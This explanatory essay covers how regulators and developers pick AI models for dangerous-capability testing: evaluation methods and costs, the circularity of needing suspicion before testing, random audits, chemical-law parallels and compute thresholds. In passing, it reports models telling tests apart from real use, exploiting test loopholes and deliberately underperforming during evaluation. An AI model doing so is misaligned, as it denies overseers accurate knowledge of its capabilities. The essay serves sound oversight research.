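# Deciding which AI models need dangerous-capability testing before they are tested

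## What dangerous-capability testing is and who decides which models get it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. A thorough evaluation takes weeks or months of skilled work, and new models appear faster than that. The companies that build the models, and the governments that oversee them, therefore have to choose a few for full testing before they have the results that would show whether they chose correctly.

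Even a specialised institute appears to study only a minority of the models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models of their day. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that exists to study such models, reports research on more than 30 systems over two years. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, uses an April 2026 copy of a data set from the research group Epoch AI that covers about 165 models at or near the frontier. The two counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

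### Basic terms

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text, code or images well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, to single out large models.

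*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, points out that training compute, like the quantity of data, is an input and not a capability in itself. To measure capabilities and compare models, people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

A developer can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it better at chemistry or to make it refuse harmful requests. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter this open-weight model, including by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot recall it. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release.

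Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. A determined user with time and money will often get more out of a model than a standard test does. For this reason, *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes test scores as typically lower bounds on capability. Scores also depend heavily on how much computing power testers allow. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers gave models different budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, for each cybersecurity task. They then estimated the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

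### What a full evaluation contains

Evaluators cannot test for the worst outcomes directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with AI help. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Every part of an evaluation is a stand-in like this, and the parts differ mainly in how closely they resemble the real situation.

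Automated question sets are the furthest from a real attack and the easiest to repeat. A program puts several hundred questions to the model and scores the answers. These tests are most useful for ruling danger out, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, even after good elicitation, is unlikely to help an attacker much. They have become less useful for this in biology. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. When a model outscores experts, evaluators can't tell from the score whether it is dangerous or merely good at tests.

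In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and works through many steps without help. One of AISI's tasks, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran leading models on it about ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had set an ordinary limit of 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete the attack.

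Red-teaming is an attempt by people, often specialists in biology or computer security, to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the exercise usually ends as soon as the harmful text appears, without establishing whether anyone could act on it. Reports also rarely compare the text with what the same person could have found through a search engine. How much red-teamers find also depends on how much access the developer gives them. Outside evaluators mostly just send prompts and read the replies, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call black-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Deeper access lets them fine-tune the model on their own data or inspect its internal computations, which can reveal capabilities that prompting misses, but it also puts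 more of the company's secrets at risk.

The closest approach to the real thing is an uplift study, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues define the result as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so that a value of 1 means no help and a value of 2 means that people did twice as well. If people without the model score zero and people with it succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning of the highest order. They also recommend a third group, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. Published studies have mostly been small. Of nine that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants.

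Some uplift studies are done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice biology tasks to 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy over two months, and coding and agent tasks to 47 people with a scientific background. Unlike a question set, such a study measures how people use a model, but it leaves out hands-on lab work.

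Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained useless ones. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did tend to get further, with a larger share of participants reaching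 the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such trials should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The trial is informative by that standard, because the top of its range is well below fivefold, but it does not rule out a doubling. Its result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. In a METR post, one of the trial's researchers adds that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well (40% never uploaded a picture),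 so the result could understate what a practised user would achieve. Still, most of the experts who made predictions beforehand had expected a larger effect, and the result counts against inferring real-world danger directly from a benchmark score.

### Cost, time and staff

No public source gives the cost of a complete evaluation of one model, but figures exist for the separate parts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs for general agent benchmarks. These benchmarks don't test for hazards, but they work in the same way as tests that do, so their costs give an idea of what hazard testing costs.

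| Part of the work | Money, time or staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building a biology question set | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars as a rule; about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench | SecureBio; METR |
| Running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000; about $320,000 with eight repeats for reliability | Hugging Face |
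| Testing by outside evaluators before release | About one week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; the EU's code of practice gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations | Charnock and colleagues |
| The laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million; four people for more than a year | METR |

Once a question set exists, running it on another model costs a small fraction of what it cost to build. Testers can also shorten it. Hugging Face reports that cut-down versions of ordinary question benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order at a hundredth of the computing cost or less. Agent tasks come closer to real work, but the best savings it reports for them are only between twofold and three-and-a-half-fold.

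Large developers are limited more by skilled staff and time than by money. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, far more than even the laboratory trial costs. METR says skilled people are scarcer than money, especially people who can run a complicated study day to day. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Hugging Face points out that money is the tighter limit for universities, journalists and public institutes, so the most independent evaluators can afford the fewest tests.

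METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, and relying on benchmarks in between. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so including another model adds little to it. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, which is not possible for a model with open weights.

Testing would leave some doubts even with more time and money. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

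### Which models, what result, what response

Which models to test, what result counts as dangerous, and what to do about a dangerous result are separate questions, though discussions of AI testing often treat them as one. A model that deserves testing can prove harmless, and a model with a dangerous capability may still be fit for release with strong safeguards. Developers sometimes have to decide what to do while the test results are still unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

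Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. One is the compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies. They recommend it only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny and some precautions in the meantime. Compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, so they think it should not determine whether a model may go ahead, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it early in development.

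A capability threshold is a level of measured dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It applies to the results of an evaluation, so it can't be used to choose which models to evaluate. Setting a threshold also requires deciding whose capability to consider. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice who has no centrifuges, but it may be much more useful to a state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear programme.

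A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that people are prepared to accept. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions but unreliable for now, because nobody can estimate such probabilities well. They would therefore use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which would guide everyday decisions. A company or regulator would first state the acceptable risk, then map the ways in which a model could lead to harm, and use that map to work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit.

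Compute is available earliest of the three measures, but it is the weakest guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues insist that the thresholds are not substitutes for one another. A compute threshold is a filter for choosing which models to test, so a company that treats a model as safe because it falls below the threshold is using that filter as if it were a test result.

### Who chooses

Developers make most of these choices themselves, under policies they write. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025, and describe most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. Legislatures set general criteria in law for which models developers must evaluate, as the European Union has done with training compute. Government bodies such as AISI in Britain and the Center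 for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States also evaluate models. Private evaluators can test a closed model before its release only if the developer gives them access. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often do so without being legally required to.

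## The circularity problem

It seems sensible to reserve full evaluations for models that someone has reason to think dangerous, but the best such reason is usually the result of an evaluation. Set out as an argument, the difficulty runs as follows:

1. Regulators should require costly testing only of models that they reasonably suspect of being dangerous.
2. Reasonable suspicion of a model needs evidence about whether that model has the dangerous capability.
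3. Only the evaluation supplies that evidence.

Therefore, regulators can never justifiably select a model for evaluation before someone has evaluated it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that nobody can reasonably suspect an untested model, so under premise 1, regulators may not require a test of it. Since this holds for every untested model, regulators could never require a first test. Hardly anyone believes that, so at least one premise must be false.

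Much of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "evidence". If it means a direct measurement of the capability, premise 3 is close to true, but premise 2 sets a far higher standard than suspicion normally requires. A doctor who finds a lump orders a biopsy without needing an earlier biopsy to justify it. If "evidence" means any fact that makes the capability more likely, premise 2 is reasonable, but premise 3 is false, because many facts about a model bear on what it can do. The argument seems sound only if the meaning changes between premises. Separating the two meanings removes the paradox, but regulators still have to decide which facts are good enough to act on.

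Real proposals run into the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes rules for frontier AI models, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the recommended precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper concedes that this is a drawback, because someone has to assess how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules cover it.

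### Which premise to reject

Advocates of precaution reject premise 1. They would test some models without any specific suspicion, because a needless test wastes a few weeks of skilled work, while a missed danger could kill people. Anderljung and colleagues come close to this view when they say regulators should assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be. But evaluators who can test 20 models a year can't test 200, so they still need a way to decide which to test first. They could start with the models that would do the most damage if they were dangerous, such as those with many users or those whose weights the developer plans to publish. How much suspicion should justify a test depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

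Premise 2 fails if evidence about a class of models can justify suspicion of one member. If evaluators have found a capability in most of the models they have tested at a certain size, they can reasonably suspect an untested model of that size of having it too. But every model belongs to many classes, and the evidence from them can conflict. A large model specialised for translation, for example, belongs to the class of large models, many of which have the capability, and to the class of translation models, none of which do. Class evidence also gives no warning of a capability that no model has yet shown, which is when a warning would be most useful.

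Most people who currently choose which models to test reject premise 3. They rely on indicators, which are facts known before the evaluation that correlate with dangerous capability, such as training compute or a benchmark score. They also use cheap tests to decide which models go on to expensive ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines a version of this approach that developers use to anticipate dangers in future models. Evaluators first work out how future models might cause harm. They then identify precursor capabilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and design tasks to test for them. If a model succeeds at these tasks, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions in place.

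Barnett and Thiergart list what has to be true for this to work. The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous capability, or a model could acquire that capability without it. The gap in training compute between the two has to be wide enough for evaluators who test at intervals to notice the precursor in time. Evaluators also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and algorithms, and use it to make accurate forecasts. Some of this is plausible in particular cases. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart know of no general method for showing that one capability must come before another, and they point out that both might arise together from a common cause. They add that forecasters had no track record at the time of writing, and that few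 generations of models may be left in which to build one.

These conditions are strict because Barnett and Thiergart ask when test results can justify confidence that a model is safe. Selecting a model for further testing requires less. A model that does well on a precursor task deserves a full evaluation even if the task is only loosely linked to the dangerous capability. The strict conditions apply again when evaluators decide to skip the models that did badly, since that decision is safe only if the dangerous capability rarely appears without the precursor. A trigger is a fact that, once true, requires a model to undergo evaluation. It always involves both decisions, because it selects some models and excuses all the others.

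### Defining a dangerous model before training

In Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues try to write a legal definition that avoids this circularity. They want it to cover only models that there is good reason to believe have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They also want developers to be able to tell whether a planned model is covered before they build it, because the rules might govern training as well as release. The definition therefore has to be based on the ingredients of training, such as data, algorithms and compute, rather than on the finished model's performance.

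The definition is meant to identify models by their capabilities, but it can use only facts available before those capabilities exist. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that there was no rigorous way to reliably determine in advance whether a planned model would have broad and dangerous capabilities. They weigh two main options but make no definite recommendation.

One way to decide which models need testing is a compute threshold. The law would treat any general-purpose model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP as potentially dangerous. Developers would know in advance whether the rules applied. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP cost close to $100 million or more at the time, so a company training such a model could also afford to comply.

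One objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces more capability each year as algorithms improve. Models trained with just under the threshold therefore become more likely to be dangerous over time. One proposed formula would lower the threshold automatically as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. This would work only as long as the benchmarks tracked dangerous capability.

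Anderljung and colleagues also worry about models that start below the compute threshold and later cross it. A developer could publish the weights of a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and someone else could continue the training until the total exceeded it. They suggest some minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would address part of the problem, but it would also extend the rules to many more models, including some from the small developers that the threshold was meant to spare.

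The other option is to compare each new model with the most capable model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. If evaluators have cleared model A, and model B is expected to perform worse, then B should be safe too. Only models expected to outperform A would fall under the rules. Unlike a fixed number, this standard rises each time evaluators clear a stronger model, so the regulated group shrinks.

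Predicting that B will perform worse than A is difficult because many features of training could affect dangerous capabilities, and some may favor A while others favor B. Model A may have used more compute and data, while model B used a more efficient algorithm or a better data set. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that B may be risky simply because it differs from A, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from important ones. The information needed to do that is often commercially sensitive and hard to interpret. In effect, the comparison requires a forecast of B's capabilities, which regulators lacked to begin with.

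Another weakness is that the comparison needs a recently cleared model as its reference point, but by 2025 several companies could not clear their own new models of the biological-weapons risk. If evaluators can no longer clear the leading models, the reference point stays fixed while new models keep improving. Eventually almost every new model is stronger than the last one cleared, and the comparison no longer helps anyone decide which ones to test.

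Anderljung and colleagues accept that any workable definition will cover some harmless models. To limit the burden, they recommend a clear exemption for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous, and suggest 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible initial cut-off. Some of them would rather drop dangerous capability from the definition and regulate any development that goes beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more compute than any model already in use. Regulators would then not need to assess danger first, but such a rule can still miss dangerous models and provides no way to find out how many.

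### Models that nobody tests

Indicators resolve the circularity for a single model, but it returns when someone asks how good an indicator is. If evaluators test only the models that the indicator flags, they can't count the models with dangerous capabilities that it missed. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients who were positive on a preliminary test, and then use only the patients who got the definitive test to judge the preliminary one.

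An invented example shows how little the results can reveal. Suppose 200 models come out in a year, the indicator flags 20, and full evaluations find a dangerous capability in 8 of them. The share of dangerous models that the indicator caught is

caught ÷ (caught + missed) = 8 ÷ (8 + missed).

Nobody knows the second number in the brackets. Both rows of the table below fit everything the evaluators have seen.

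| | Dangerous among the 20 flagged | Dangerous among the 180 unflagged | Share of dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent indicator | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Poor indicator | 8 | 18 | 31% |

Testing more flagged models would not help tell the rows apart. Evaluators can count the false alarms, here the 12 flagged models that proved harmless, but not the misses. Companies that complain of needless testing can therefore cite figures, while people who think a threshold is too high cannot, so the pressure will probably tend to be towards testing fewer models. Harm after release may eventually expose a missed model, but only if investigators trace the harm back to it, and by then the weights may be public.

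The remedy is to pick some unflagged models at random and give them the same full evaluation. Suppose that a share p of the unflagged models is dangerous. The probability that n randomly chosen models all prove harmless is then roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at the usual 95% level of confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

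(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If evaluators test 30 unflagged models and find nothing, the upper bound is 3/30, or 10% (the exact formula gives 9.5%). If the true share were higher than that, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of 30 would be less than one in twenty.

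This is less reassuring than it may sound. Ten per cent of the 180 unflagged models is 18, the number in the "poor indicator" row, so even if 30 additional evaluations found no dangerous models, the indicator might still be missing about two-thirds of them. (Correcting for sampling from a pool of only 180 lowers the bound slightly, to 15 models.) When dangerous models are rare, even a small share of a large unflagged group can outnumber the ones that the indicator caught. Thirty evaluations would also be a large undertaking, even for AISI. To be 95% confident that the indicator had missed no more than two dangerous models, and so had caught at least 80% of them, evaluators would have to test 114 of the 180 and find no dangerous ones.

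A positive result is far more informative. Finding one dangerous model in a random sample of 30 proves that the indicator misses some, and suggests that there are about six among the 180, though with wide uncertainty. Evaluators can also get more from a small budget by sampling more heavily where they expect to find misses. For example, they might test half of the models just below a compute threshold and one in twenty of the rest. To estimate the total, they would count each dangerous model found in the first group as two and each one found in the second as twenty. They still have to choose randomly within each group, because they would learn little about the other models if they tested only those that look most worrying.

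Random audits have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Barnett and Thiergart warn that elicitation may fail, either because evaluators don't know the best methods or because the model deliberately underperforms. An audit that uses the same flawed evaluation will then clear dangerous models too. Its results also go out of date, because a sample of last year's models is weak evidence about models built with this year's methods. For closed models, evaluators would need either the developers' consent or a legal power to demand access. A regulator with that power would have to partly give up premise 1, because checking its selection rule would mean requiring costly tests of models it has no particular reason to suspect.

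### The same problem in chemical law

American regulators have faced a similar problem with industrial chemicals since 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. Section 4 of the Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test a chemical. Originally, the EPA first had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, that existing data were insufficient to judge its effects, and that testing was necessary to get the data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called the requirement a "Catch-22" because the EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence.

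The law also let the EPA require tests without evidence of toxicity if companies made the chemical in substantial quantities and enough of it reached people or the environment. A federal appeals court generally upheld such a rule for the solvent cumene, according to the ELR summary of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). But the EPA still had to make findings about each chemical and defend them in court.

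The leading case on how much evidence of risk the EPA needed before it could require testing is the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). It concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a colourless liquid used to make other industrial chemicals. The EPA had some animal studies of the acid, which it admitted had weaknesses, and studies in which chemicals of similar structure had caused cancer in laboratory animals. As evidence of exposure, it noted that about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of the acid a year and that no federal rule made them wear gloves. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court held that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspicion, although a hunch would not be enough.

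The judges' reasoning bears directly on premise 2. They cited a 1976 House of Representatives report, which explained that requiring proof of an unreasonable risk before ordering tests would defeat the section's purpose. If the agency could already prove the risk, it should be regulating the chemical instead. The law therefore set a lower standard of evidence for testing than for regulation, and the EPA could meet it partly with evidence about a class of similar substances.

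This lower standard produced little testing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. Nearly a decade later, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works still put the total at about 200 in its report on the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2015). The committee noted concern that the law required the EPA to make a finding before it could order tests, and that this finding was often hard to make without the information the tests would provide.

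Besides the circularity, the committee also blamed the slow process of making a formal rule for each chemical, which could take many years. Some of the other 62,000 chemicals may not have needed testing, and the GAO notes that companies had volunteered data on about 2,800 chemicals. Still, the history suggests that a modest legal standard is not enough if the regulator has to gather and defend evidence separately for every product.

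Congress amended the Act in 2016. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, keeps the old routes and also lets the EPA require new information that it needs to review a new chemical or carry out a risk evaluation. The EPA can do this by order, which is faster than making a rule, without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. It must explain why it needs the information and how it used what was already available, and it must normally begin with screening-level tests or a review of existing information before it requires more advanced testing.

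In 2022 the EPA used the new power to order a study, which it estimated would cost $288,283, of whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms reproduction in birds. In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* (2024), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges held that the agency did not have to demonstrate a particular level of exposure before ordering the test. But all three struck down the order because the EPA's public documents did not adequately explain how it had used existing studies, whether non-animal methods would suffice, or whether it had considered costs and laboratory availability. Some of the missing explanations were in unpublished files. The amendment removed the need to show a possible risk first, but the EPA still has to justify each order with evidence.

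The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, relies on quantity instead. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it and supply safety data. Article 12 requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The lowest band requires basic information, such as whether the substance irritates skin, and the higher bands add longer animal studies and reproductive studies. The tonnage alone creates the duty, so regulators do not have to suspect a hazard first. Congress chose not to give the EPA an equivalent power. The 2016 amendment lets the agency require data to decide which chemicals to examine first, but the U.S. Code forbids it to use that power to set a general minimum data requirement.

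Like the REACH tonnage bands, a compute threshold is a number that companies know in advance and that applies without any finding of danger. But the risk from a chemical depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people, and tonnage is a rough guide only to the second. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which corresponds more closely to toxicity. The nearest equivalent of tonnage for AI would be the number of people who use a model or the number of copies in circulation. REACH therefore supports a trigger based on use more than it supports one based on compute.

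Even a trigger based on use would suit AI less well than tonnage suits chemicals, because a single user of an obscure model might in principle cause a catastrophe, while a substance made in tiny amounts can usually injure only a few people. Deliberate misuse is also central to dangerous-capability testing, but the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works said it did not intend its chemicals bill to make the EPA assess such misuse.

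Chemicals also stay the same, so a test result stays useful for decades and a regulator can wait for it. A government committee singled out 2-ethylhexanoic acid for testing in May 1984, and the last results reached the EPA in June 1988. AI developers can alter a model after its evaluation by training it further or giving it new tools, and by the end of a four-year procedure most users would have moved on to its successors. AI regulators have an easier task in one respect, because they face a few hundred leading models instead of 62,000 chemicals. Testing a substantial random share of the unflagged models is therefore conceivable, though it would be expensive.

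## Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to select models for testing. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025 set it at 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether a compute threshold selects the right models depends on how accurately people can measure compute and how closely compute tracks dangerous capability.

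### Estimating training compute

Each time a language model processes a token, the computer multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training also needs a second pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the first, or four more operations per weight. For a model with N weights (also called parameters) and D training tokens, the total is therefore

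training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive this rule with an additional term for the compute used to relate tokens to one another. They drop that term because most training uses short passages of text, for which it is usually small.

Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

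6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU's line. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the model. According to DeepSeek's technical report, 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

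6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a third of the EU's threshold. Wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is well above it.

If a developer doesn't publish these numbers, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or about 4,000 running for three months. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at top speed.

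For models with neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI derived them by assuming that it does.

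### Why compute predicts capability

The main evidence for compute as an indicator comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a widely used version:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. More compute lets a developer increase N and D, which shrinks the other two terms, so loss falls steadily and predictably.

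Skill at a particular task is harder to predict than loss, which measures average error in predicting text. Researchers often model accuracy on a task as an S-shaped function of loss, so accuracy may stay near zero over a wide range of training compute and then rise quickly. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care more about particular tasks, such as carrying out a network attack, than about average text prediction.

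Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because every link is imperfect. As an illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. A trigger for capability evaluations depends only on the first two links, so the relevant correlation would be 0.64.

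In Epoch AI's check of its own method, scores on standard benchmarks placed most models within a factor of five of their true training compute, among models of similar efficiency. This suggests that compute can quite reliably separate a model trained with 10²² FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, but is a poor guide to which of two models near the threshold is more capable.

### The case for a first filter

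Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can therefore take precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes a similar case. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

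Training compute is fairly hard to game. A developer could make a model do badly on a chosen benchmark while keeping its abilities, but using less compute to stay under a threshold produces a weaker model with the same training method. Outsiders can also check the figure in principle, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model or its data.

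Nobody yet makes such checks routinely. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures that developers reported. In cooperative conditions, software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing. Transformer's opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right about hiding a whole training run, but it is less convincing about a developer just above the threshold who makes favourable accounting choices.

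Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers from testing. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. These figures assume an optimistic rental price and leave out staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. But the protection weakens over time, because the computation a dollar buys on chips used for AI has doubled about every 2.1 years.

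Both papers recommend compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger cheap and reversible duties, while costly or permanent ones should depend on a better measure. Any precautions triggered by a compute threshold should therefore be temporary, so the developer can drop them if the evaluation finds no danger. Transformer argues that without any filter, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly on models that could be expected to pose no such danger, and that only the largest companies could afford this.

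When a compute threshold is used only to decide which models to test, evaluation corrects the mistake of selecting a harmless model. But nobody goes on to evaluate models below the threshold, so a dangerous one there would be missed. The serious objections to using compute are therefore about how a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

### Better data and algorithms

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that any fixed threshold could quickly become obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the evidence for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but others can check most of its examples.

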